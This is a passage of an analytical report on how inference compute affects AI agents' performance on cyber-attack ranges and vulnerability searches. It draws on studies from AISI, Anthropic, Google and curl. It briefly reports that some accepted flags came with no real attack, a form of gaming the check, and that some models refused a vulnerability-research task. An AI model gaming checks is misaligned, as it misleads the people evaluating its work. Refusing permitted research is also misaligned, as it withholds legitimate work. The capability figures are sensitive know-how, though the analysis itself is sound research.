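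An agent may have to complete many steps before it knows whether its approach can succeed. A password found on one machine might unlock the next one or be useless. Only full control of the network proves that the whole attack worked. AISI therefore also counts completed steps, which lets it compare models that never complete the attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete attack, in April 2026. With 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack. AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

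Small improvements on individual steps can greatly increase how often a model completes the whole attack. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need a success rate of 96.3 percent on each step, including retries, to finish in 30 percent of attempts, and 98.4 percent to finish in 60 percent. A gain of about two points per step would double the number of complete attacks. The steps are not equally hard, so an average of 22 out of 32 steps does not mean that the model is two-thirds of the way to finishing.

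AISI reported in July that no model it tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. The task takes an expert 20 hours, so that is 1.5 million tokens per hour of expert work, which agrees with the estimate of millions of tokens for an hour-long task. A test with the common limit of 2.5 million tokens would have shown no complete attacks.

Step counts can also show where an agent gets stuck. AISI has a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the systems that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI found that the model had got stuck in the office network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. The later version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

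An attempt that uses the full 100 million tokens on a range costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. It costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models whose weights anyone can download. But a low price per token does not guarantee a low price per success. GLM-5.2 gets about as far in The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, which has not completed it.

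### Zero Energy

AISI designed The Last Ones with weaknesses for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI built the range over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

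AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

| Model | Result | Median time to solve | Median cost to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Constantin, besides running existing hacking tools, the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Long attempts should help most with this kind of work, because the result of one experiment determines what to try next.

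GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on this range, which shows that it is reliable there but not that it always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would still succeed twelve times in a row about once in 20 such tests. The count for GPT-6 Astra leaves out unfinished runs, so its true success rate could be somewhat lower than it appears in the table.

GPT-6.2 Astra also needed much less compute than GPT-6 Astra, and its median cost was about 60 percent lower. A fixed budget of $200 per run would have been enough for GPT-6.2 Astra at least half the time. GPT-6 Astra solved every run it completed, but it would have failed at least half of its runs with that limit.

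GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. The model nearly completes The Last Ones, so it can sustain a long attack when a network is weak enough. It may have failed on Zero Energy because it lacked a necessary skill or because it needed more compute than it had. Only a curve of its progress against tokens could distinguish these explanations. A larger budget would probably not have helped if the model stopped making progress early, but if it was still advancing at the end, its score of zero partly reflects the token limit.

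AISI said in April that success on its earlier ranges did not show whether a model could attack well-defended systems. The December result provides some evidence on this, since the newer models attacked a network with better security and found routes that nobody had planted. Zero Energy is still a simulation, though, and a real company may notice an intruder and respond.

### Evidence that more tokens do not always help

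Longer attempts help some models much less than others. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that two of five models levelled off before reaching 100 million tokens. One was Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, which seems to have reached steps it could not do. The other was the later version of Mythos Preview, which already completed most of the steps. A flat curve can mean that a model is too weak to benefit from more compute or that it has little left to gain.

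On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, even o3 from April 2025. But the researchers counted a model as improving if it gained at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. An evaluator would hardly notice a one-point gain, and an attacker would rarely want to pay for it.

AISI notes in its July report that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the suite. An evaluator who tests only the newest model with a large budget could miss something an older model can do.

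*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov et al., 2026) seems to contradict AISI more directly. The study tested ten models on ten capture-the-flag challenges of low to moderate difficulty, with three attempts at each challenge and at most 60 steps per attempt. Agents rarely solve such challenges completely, so the researchers divided each one into checkpoints from a published solution, such as finding a password or gaining access to the machine.

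One language model summarised the record of each attempt, and another decided which checkpoints the agent had reached. The best pair of models agreed with human reviewers almost as well as the reviewers agreed with one another (0.72 versus 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But every pair that used one particular model for the summaries agreed with the reviewers less often than expected by chance.

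| Model | Tokens (millions) | Steps per attempt | Checkpoints reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 31.9 | 57.0 | 35% |
| MiniMax-M1 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 22% |
| Devstral 2512 | 56.0 | 53.2 | 21% |
| MiMo-V2 Flash | 58.1 | 59.7 | 20% |
| Palmyra X5 | 20.6 | 42.7 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.7 | 48.9 | 16% |
| Nova-2 Lite | 46.4 | 55.4 | 13% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 8.8 | 23.1 | 12% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 16.6 | 31.0 | 12% |
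| Nemotron-3 Nano | 18.8 | 43.6 | 5% |

Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that using more tokens did not reliably predict better results. GPT-5.1 Codex Max reached the most checkpoints and used fewer tokens than four of the weaker models. MiMo-V2 Flash used almost three times as many tokens as Palmyra X5 but did only as well.

Across the ten models, tokens and checkpoints are weakly correlated, at about 0.39 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Without GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the correlation is about 0.62. With so few models, either number could easily be due to chance.

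The attempts may also have been much shorter than the table suggests. The paper gives the token figures as averages per challenge, but says that running all ten models on all ten challenges costs only about $70. At the listed prices, 31.9 million tokens per challenge would cost about $400 for GPT-5.1 Codex Max alone. The figures are therefore probably totals for all ten challenges, so the average attempt would be about 3 million tokens. This does not affect the comparison between models, but it would put most attempts well below the budgets at which AISI saw its late successes.

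### Why the results do not conflict

AISI changed the budget and measured how the same model's success changed, while Al-Kaswan and colleagues gave every model the same step limit and compared how many tokens each used. Unlike a budget, token use depends on how quickly an agent succeeds, how soon it gives up and how much text it reads.

Models that use more tokens can solve fewer tasks, even though a larger budget might raise every model's success. Suppose two models each have a budget of 10 million tokens per task and use all of it on the tasks they fail. The strong model solves 80 percent of its tasks, using 2 million tokens on each, so it averages 3.6 million tokens per task. The weak model solves 10 percent, using 5 million tokens on each, so it averages 9.5 million.

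Agents can also use more tokens on tasks where they make less progress. In the tests by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, agents used the most tokens, 41.2 million, on the challenge where they made the least progress, reaching 10.1 percent of its checkpoints. On the easiest challenge, they reached 24.6 percent with 27.2 million tokens. The extra tokens were probably a result of the difficulty rather than a cause of the failures.

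Evidence against AISI's finding would have to show that the same models gain nothing from more steps. Al-Kaswan and colleagues did not test this, but raising the limit from 60 steps to 1,000 would probably have added little for their agents. The agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps, then tended to get lost. Some repeated commands that had already failed or started again several times. They rarely saved intermediate results, so they often had to redo earlier work.

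That would still be consistent with AISI's results, since AISI describes the same weaknesses in older models. The researchers chose only fairly cheap models, and several of the ten were small or old by 2026. The scaffold may have contributed too, because it kept the full history of an attempt instead of summarising it. Running the same models with AISI's scaffold and a much higher step limit would show how much of the early plateau came from the models.

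## What searches for unknown vulnerabilities show

Most of the tests described so far start from something the evaluators already know, such as a flag they hid or a flaw that developers have fixed. In a search for unknown vulnerabilities, the agent gets a program, and nobody knows how many flaws it contains.

A crash can confirm that a bug is real, but not that it is serious. When a run finds nothing, no automatic check can determine whether the program has no flaws or the model missed one. Nobody can calculate a success rate, because the total number of flaws is unknown. More inference compute can produce more findings, but people still have to decide when to stop searching and which findings deserve attention.

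### Anthropic's searches in April 2026

Carlini and colleagues describe a simple setup in which Anthropic had Mythos Preview search widely used open-source software for vulnerabilities. In each run, one agent got an isolated copy of a project and a short request to find a vulnerability. The agent read the code, ran the program to test its suspicions, and then either wrote a bug report or said it had found nothing. The researchers pointed different runs at different files to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. A final agent filtered out bugs that were real but too obscure to matter.

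About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up a serious 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a library that handles video, cost about $10,000 and turned up a 16-year-old flaw that earlier fuzzing and human review had missed, along with several other important vulnerabilities.

The single run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this number makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. Someone looking for that particular flaw would have had to pay for the whole search, which cost up to 400 times as much. If any of the several dozen findings would do, the average cost was a few hundred dollars each. Neither the total nor the average includes the cost of having people check the findings.

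The OpenBSD search also differs from a thousand attempts at one task. The runs covered different files, so only a few may have covered the vulnerable one, and their chance of success could have been much higher than one in a thousand. Anthropic gives only the total number of findings, not how many came from earlier or later runs, so nobody can draw a scaling curve for the search or say whether spending another $20,000 would have produced as many new findings.

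More runs did not always produce a working exploit. Several thousand scans of the Linux kernel found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but Mythos Preview could not exploit any of them because of the kernel's layered defenses. It succeeded in attacks that start from an ordinary user account on the machine, sometimes combining up to four flaws to gain full control.

Anthropic's test on about 7,000 entry points, graded on its five-step scale for crashes, also included two earlier models.

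| Model | Crashes at the two lowest steps | Crashes at steps three and four | Full control (step five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 595 | A handful | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused a little more than twice as many minor crashes as the older models, but the difference was larger for the most severe outcomes. The test used only one run per entry point, so it cannot show how far the older models would have caught up with more compute. No takeovers in 7,000 runs is consistent with an average success rate as high as about 1 in 2,300, so ten times as many runs might have produced anywhere from zero to about 30 takeovers.

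### Planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge

Organisers can measure how complete a search is if they plant the flaws themselves. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the competition, explains that teams built systems that had to find and patch vulnerabilities in open-source C and Java programs without human help.

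In the final round in August 2025, the teams together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a total of 70 known flaws, so the teams found 77 percent and patched 61 percent. DARPA's announcement of the results gives higher figures, 86 and 68 percent, which match the total of 63 challenges in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* from ARPA-H, the US health research agency that worked on the competition. The announcement describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws that teams had identified, but 43 of 54 is 80 percent. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37 percent and patched 25 percent, by DARPA's figures.

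The teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote 11 patches for real flaws. Maintainers had independently found and patched one of the 18. Nobody knows how many real flaws there were in the 54 million lines of code that the systems analysed, so the percentage found can't be calculated.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task. A success could be a demonstrated vulnerability, a patch, an assessment of a warning from another tool, or a bundle of these. The teams spent $359,000 in total, with $82,000 going to language models and the rest to other computing. That total implies about 2,400 successes, far more than the 72 distinct flaws, planted and real, presumably because several teams solved the same tasks and every success counted. The average cost per distinct flaw was about $5,000, including patching.

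DARPA then offered the finalists up to $1.4 million for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 flaws by the time this round ended in March 2026.

### Google's Big Sleep

Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's security research team, developed Big Sleep, an agent that searches for vulnerabilities. Project Zero (2024) announced the agent's first real-world find, a flaw in the database software SQLite. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release.

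The latest published totals for Big Sleep cover only Chrome's V8 engine, from April to September 2026. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares them with Fuzzilli's, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines. Big Sleep reviews new code once a day and writes a test input for each bug it finds, while Fuzzilli runs continuously.

| | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| Bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
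| Of these, reports that led to a fix and were not marked as duplicates | 45 | 37 |

For both tools, only about one report in ten ended up in the last row. Many of Big Sleep's other reports were correct but described configuration problems with little effect on security. Duplicates are also hard to remove, because two inputs can trigger the same flaw but leave slightly different crash records, which the reporting system then treats as two bugs. A count of crashes can therefore overstate the number of flaws even if every crash is real.

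Groß does not compare the cost per bug, because Google has not tuned either system for it.

Each of the two tools missed many flaws that the other found. Groß measured an overlap of 25 percent in the bug reports and about 60 percent in separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023.

The overlap between two searches can also suggest how many flaws both have missed. Suppose two independent searches find 40 flaws each, and 10 of these are the same. The second search found a quarter of the first one's flaws, so it may have found a quarter of all the flaws. That would mean 160 in total, 90 of them still unknown. If the searches had 24 flaws in common, the estimate would be about 67 in total, with 11 unknown. For Big Sleep and Fuzzilli, the estimate would be very rough, because the two methods differ in which kinds of flaws they are good at finding. In Google's *Stronger with every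 update* (2026), the Chrome security team writes that fuzzing remains especially good at finding bugs that involve distant parts of the code.

### A search with no automatic check

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 100 times to look for flaws in about 3,300 lines from the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The code contained a flaw that Heelan had already found by hand. The model had no tools, so it could only read the code and report what it suspected, without running anything to test its suspicions.

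o3 reported the known flaw in 8 runs and found no bug in 66. Another 28 reports were false. These counts add up to 102, which Heelan does not explain. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none.

o3 did well by pass@k, since with an 8 percent chance per run, 50 runs would find the flaw more than 98 percent of the time. But those runs would also produce about 14 false reports alongside about four correct ones, and someone would have to read them all to find the correct ones. As with a faulty verifier, doing more runs would not change the proportion of reports that are correct, which is about two in nine.

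o3 did much worse when Heelan supplied about 12,000 lines of code, finding the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. Among the other reports, Heelan noticed one that described a similar flaw nobody had known about. Heelan estimated that there were about 50 false reports for every correct one. If an expert needs half an hour to dismiss each false report, finding one real flaw takes about 25 hours of reading.

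Heelan realised from the new report that the fix Heelan had proposed for the first flaw was not sufficient. Some of o3's earlier reports had already described the same problem, but Heelan doubted that anyone would read them closely enough to notice when so many reports were false. In reply to a comment on the post, Heelan added that with some way to verify the reports, it would not matter if 99 percent of them were nonsense.

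### False reports, then too many good ones

Many people ran similar searches and sent the results to maintainers without checking them. One of the most affected projects was curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. It had paid rewards for vulnerabilities since 2019. Its lead developer wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) that about 20 percent of the reports curl received in the first half of 2025 were worthless AI output, and that only about 5 percent of all reports had described real vulnerabilities.

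These reports could look thorough. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) gives an example that named a nonexistent function and described a crash that never happened. Running the supposed test would have exposed the report immediately, but the sender had left that to the maintainers.

According to LWN, Stenberg first required people to declare whether they had used AI. After three or four reports, they stopped admitting it. Banning them did not help, because they could open new accounts, and public shaming worked only partly. The project ended its rewards in January 2026.

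By October 2026, the problem had shifted from the quality of AI reports to their number. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, rejects the advice to ignore these reports and calls them "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". The project received about two reports a week in mid-2025. In one week of October 2026, about ten arrived every day, and thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for publication, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

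Accurate reports take longer to handle than nonsense because maintainers cannot dismiss them at a glance. Stenberg estimates that each report takes hours to days to handle, though the fix is usually quick. The curl security team had seven members in September 2025 (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). At three hours each, ten reports a day would take 30 hours of work. Some of that work is wasted on duplicates, since several people run the same tools on the same code. AI reports also often describe a real bug but misjudge whether it affects security.

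The flood of reports led curl to ask people, from October 26, to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. It now keeps only the more serious ones private until there is a fix. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that more than 90 percent of the reports of recent years fell below the threshold for private handling, and that the main maintainers are close to the limit of what they can manage.

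Ten days after the change, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email from a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. The email listed 44 as low severity and one as medium, along with 23 ordinary bugs (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Each finding came with a way to reproduce it, and many had a suggested patch. Such findings are much more useful than the reports of 2025, but people still had to decide which of the 45 were security problems.

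### How the cost moves from machines to people

Judging a bug's severity, reporting it to the maintainers and fixing it take longer than confirming a crash, and until recently people did almost all of this work.

Anthropic hired security contractors to review Mythos Preview's most serious findings before sending them to maintainers. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of 198 reports, and were within one level of it in 98 percent. Carlini and colleagues conclude that, if this agreement holds for the remaining findings, Anthropic has found more than a thousand critical vulnerabilities and thousands of high-severity ones.

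The agreement is good evidence that the model can sort its own findings, but the extrapolation is less certain. Anthropic sends the bugs it considers most severe to the contractors, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest. If the contractors saw the model's rating before choosing their own, the rating may also have influenced them.

When Anthropic published these results in April, maintainers had completely patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Part of the delay came from Anthropic's own review, since it holds each report until a person has checked it, to avoid overwhelming maintainers. More search would do little for users until review and repair caught up. Anthropic says it may eventually have to relax the requirement for a human check.

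The Chrome team has more staff and has automated much of this work. Sorting one security report used to take a person 5 to 30 minutes, sometimes longer. Now a system filters out spam and duplicates, tries to reproduce the bug, estimates its severity and sends it to the right developer. Other agents propose fixes and write tests. Google estimates the new process saves hundreds of hours of developer time a month. Chrome fixed 1,072 security bugs in two consecutive releases in 2026, more than in the previous 23 releases combined. This total covers bugs from all sources, not just Big Sleep. The team also runs its models over the same code several times, because one run can find bugs that another misses.

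Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* reports that over ten months, a search tool at Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, produced tens of thousands of findings that needed sorting. These had led to 12 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, with about a dozen more on the way. Comparing entries with findings overstates the share that were useless, because flaws in a company's private code usually get no entry. In one investigation of stolen code, the tool found more than 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days.

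*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) argues that the bottleneck is now deciding which possible flaws are real, because anyone can run a capable model to find them. Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, suspects that attackers have the same problem.

That is probably true of attackers who only have a list of suspected flaws. But an attacker whose model can also write exploits can sort the findings by checking which exploits work, and needs only one that does. The attacker doesn't have to rate, explain or repair the other findings. Defenders can also use exploits to sort findings. In one case Carlini and colleagues describe, a standard defense appeared from the code to block an attack, and only a working exploit showed that it did not.

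### Checking is also expensive for the agent

*Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) measured how much of a search goes to checking suspected vulnerabilities before any person is involved. The study covered 300 searches of open-source projects by Qwen3.8-Flash, a small, low-cost model. Another agent based on the same model labelled each step as forming a suspicion, verifying one, or something else.

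Verification took 73.8 percent of the time, and forming suspicions took 7.3 percent. Verifying one suspicion took about 11 times as long as forming one. The average search produced 32 suspicions, and the agents began to verify 24 of them. They gave up on 63 percent of these checks before reaching a conclusion, so they settled only about nine suspicions per search.

The researchers counted unclear steps as verification, so the true share of verification may be somewhat lower. The labels also come from a language model. All 300 searches used a single model, and stronger models may divide their time differently.

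This is compatible with solutions to cyber tasks being easy to check, because Zhang and colleagues use "verification" for everything between a suspicion and a conclusion, including tracing how data moves through the program and constructing an input that makes it crash. Once the agent has such an input, running it with a sanitizer is quick. Producing the input takes longer, and the agent may spend hours on a suspicion that turns out to be wrong.

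The researchers then tested whether verification limits the number of finds. They added five decoys to each of 70 copies of real projects. A decoy looks like a vulnerability, but its dangerous code can never run because no input can meet the condition that triggers it. Proving this without secret information requires solving a hard mathematical problem. Five models searched the original and altered copies with the same limits of three hours and 300 rounds.

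With the decoys in place, the models found between 38.7 and 60.4 percent fewer real vulnerabilities. They used between 31 and 52 percent of the tokens they wrote to investigate decoys, and the models that used the most this way also had the largest drops in vulnerabilities found. Warning one model that there might be decoys helped only partly, as it still found 37.2 percent fewer vulnerabilities than it did in the original code with the same warning.

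These results support the view that verification is the bottleneck, at least for the five open models tested. The team ran each setup only once and left out Claude and GPT models because they refused the task. A larger budget could recover some of the lost finds, though the experiment does not show how much larger. Decoys would also mislead anyone searching the same code to help its maintainers, unless the maintainers shared the secret.

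### An attack on a signature scheme

Some discoveries have neither a flag nor a crash to confirm them. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had come through two years of expert review, but nobody had deployed it yet. Mythos Preview worked with one researcher for 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, to find the attack, which effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys.

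Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the work an attacker has to do. Breaking a key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Halving the strength to 64 bits reduces that to about 2⁶⁴ steps, dividing the work by roughly 18 billion billion.

A cryptographic attack can matter even if it takes too much computation to carry out in full, so researchers can't always demonstrate it. They can try it on smaller keys, but the claim about full-size keys depends on a mathematical argument that specialists have to judge. In HAWK's case, confirmation came the next day, when its designers withdrew the scheme, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

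Human checking worked well here because a few people who knew the scheme thoroughly had only one important claim to check. curl's maintainers have the expertise too, but they get ten reports a day, most of them about minor problems. Like the $50 figure for the OpenBSD run, the $100,000 may leave out failed attempts. If Mythos Preview attacked other schemes without success, the real cost per discovery is higher.

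### Were the claims about Mythos overstated?

Anthropic's April announcement described Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about finding vulnerabilities than about exploiting them.

The evidence on exploits was clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The critics who had said the two models were about equally good were relying on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview or on benchmarks that were nearly saturated.

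Epoch AI could not separate the model's effect on vulnerability discovery from the effect of spending. Twenty-one organisations reported high-severity and critical flaws at a rate 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in model usage to organisations that wanted to secure their software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much compute, and no unsaturated benchmark was available to test this.

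Earlier systems could also find flaws in well-tested software. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company AISLE, whose AI system was the first to discover all twelve vulnerabilities announced in January 2026 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AISLE also claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented. That is weaker evidence, because recognising a flaw that someone has already located is easier than finding it in a whole project.

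Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in searching for unknown vulnerabilities were probably fewer false reports and better judgments of severity. Both reduce the work that follows each find, which matters a great deal if people's time is the limiting factor.

Not everyone trusts the evidence Anthropic supplied. *Against credulous AI hype* argues that readers should treat the documents published with a new model as advertising, and criticises the podcast host Rob Wiblin for repeating Anthropic's claims with little analysis. Wiblin responds to the charge of alarmism in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, where he puts the odds that the claims were overstated at 50/50. Neither piece is a direct reply to Epoch AI.

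The sceptics' argument is stronger for discovery than for exploits. AISI and other outside groups have tested Mythos Preview's ability to attack systems, but the thousands of unpatched vulnerabilities were mostly known only to Anthropic when it announced them. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of some of the unpublished reports and exploits, and promised to release the documents once the disclosure period ended. The fingerprints can then prove that the documents existed in April and have not changed since, but not that the flaws are as serious as the documents say.

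Mythos Preview's least impressive result came from curl. The model's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* records that the word "confirmed" amused Stenberg. Epoch AI counted one as a real, low-severity vulnerability and the other four as false positives. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools. Epoch AI took this as a sign that other AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found.

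That may be right, but it does not mean that little was left to find. By late October, curl had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication. Some may be in code written after the spring, but others were probably already there when Mythos Preview and the earlier tools searched curl.

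## How cyber tasks compare with mathematics and coding

Checks based on flags and crashes sometimes count the wrong thing as a success, and no check can show that a program has no flaws left. Mathematics and coding have unreliable checks too. If extra inference compute helps most where checking is easy, cyber tasks should gain more than another field only if their checks are better.

### Six kinds of check

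A formal proof checker comes closest to a perfect verifier. Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs, and its kernel, or core program, checks that every step follows from the rules. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 open problems from mathematician Paul Erdős's collection that models must prove or disprove in Lean. A tool called Comparator accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the required statement, assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and passes when the kernel rechecks it from scratch.

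The main remaining risk is that someone translates a conjecture into Lean wrongly, in which case the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. Adamczewski and Bloom report that 50 of the statements in *FrontierMath Erdős* came from a public library, and that Bloom reviewed the 18 that the team had produced with AI.

This reliability requires more work from the solver. An OpenAI model resolved another Erdős conjecture with an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematical writing. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the written proof could cite.

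Other benchmarks of open problems ask for an object that a program can test, such as a graph with certain properties. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that such a test can confirm that an object works, but not that no such object exists. Crash checks have the same weakness, because they can show that a program has a bug but not that it has none. The Erdős benchmark avoids this weakness by accepting disproofs.

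Comparing a submission with a known answer takes little effort, but someone has to write the answer and get it right. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath's problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a language model judges whether an answer means the same as the official one. McFadyen and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o-mini, with two stronger models that almost always gave the same verdicts as each other. GPT-4o-mini accepted 1 of 2,186 wrong answers but rejected 22 of 184 right ones.

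Unit tests give wrong results more often. SWE-Bench Pro is a set of programming tasks based on changes to real software, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of its tasks are broken. In most of these, a correct program can fail because the tests require details that the instructions leave out or contradict. Other tests check so little that an incomplete program passes. OpenAI's AI-assisted review found this to be the main problem in 4 percent of all tasks, while its human reviewers put the figure at 9 percent.

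HealthBench is a set of medical conversations, each with a rubric in which physicians listed criteria and assigned points to them. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 271 answers on which two strong judges roughly agreed. On about 35 percent of these answers, GPT-4o-mini's score differed from the judges' scores by more than 0.2, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1. Its scores were too high about as often as they were too low.

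| Check | Cost | Typical error | Can the agent use it while working? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | Low for the evaluator, high for the solver, who has to write the proof in Lean | The Lean statement does not match the problem | Yes, on every draft |
| Known final answer | Low once someone has written the answer | The problem or its answer is wrong | No, though it can sometimes test parts of its work |
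| Unit tests | Low once someone has written the tests | They reject correct programs or accept incomplete ones | Partly, because it can run its own tests but not the hidden ones |
| Flag | Very low | The agent got the flag without the intended attack | Often, because flags have a recognisable form |
| Crash | Low, usually two runs of a program | The input triggered a different flaw | Yes, though it may not know which flaw it triggered |
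| Expert rubric | High, because experts write the criteria and a model applies each one | Judges disagree about the score | No |

Cyber checks have an advantage over a known answer or a rubric because the agent can often apply them, at least roughly, during the attempt. They are not unusually accurate, however. Milner and colleagues found no supporting attack or reasoning behind 16 percent of accepted flags, and Ding and Wu traced 7 percent of accepted crashes to the wrong flaw.

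### Seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They used five benchmarks outside security: FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, HealthBench, SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Each model made five attempts at every task with oracle feedback and five without. The researchers then added AISI's existing results on its 71 capture-the-flag tasks and The Last Ones, which brought the total to seven benchmarks and 12 models.

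Their scaling curve shows the average score at each token budget. For attempt *i*, let *s*ᵢ be the best score it reaches and *κ*ᵢ the number of tokens it has used when it first reaches that score. At budget *t*, the attempt counts as

*S*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*ᵢ if *κ*ᵢ ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise

The curve is the average of *S*ᵢ(*t*) over all attempts. On most of the benchmarks, *s*ᵢ is 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failure. If three of five attempts succeed, one each after 2, 6 and 20 million tokens, the curve rises to 20, 40 and 60 percent at those points.

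This definition credits any correct submission, even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. The curves without feedback therefore somewhat overstate the results a user would get, because the user would not know which submission to keep. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often abandoned a good answer, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro.

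For each benchmark outside security, the researchers compared scores at a typical published budget with scores at their own larger budget. Where published budgets covered a range, they used the highest. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Expanded budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
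|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The FrontierMath result is the least certain because the researchers used only 12 of the benchmark's problems, so consistently solving one more problem raises a model's score by more than 8 points. The newer models may also have seen some of these public problems during training.

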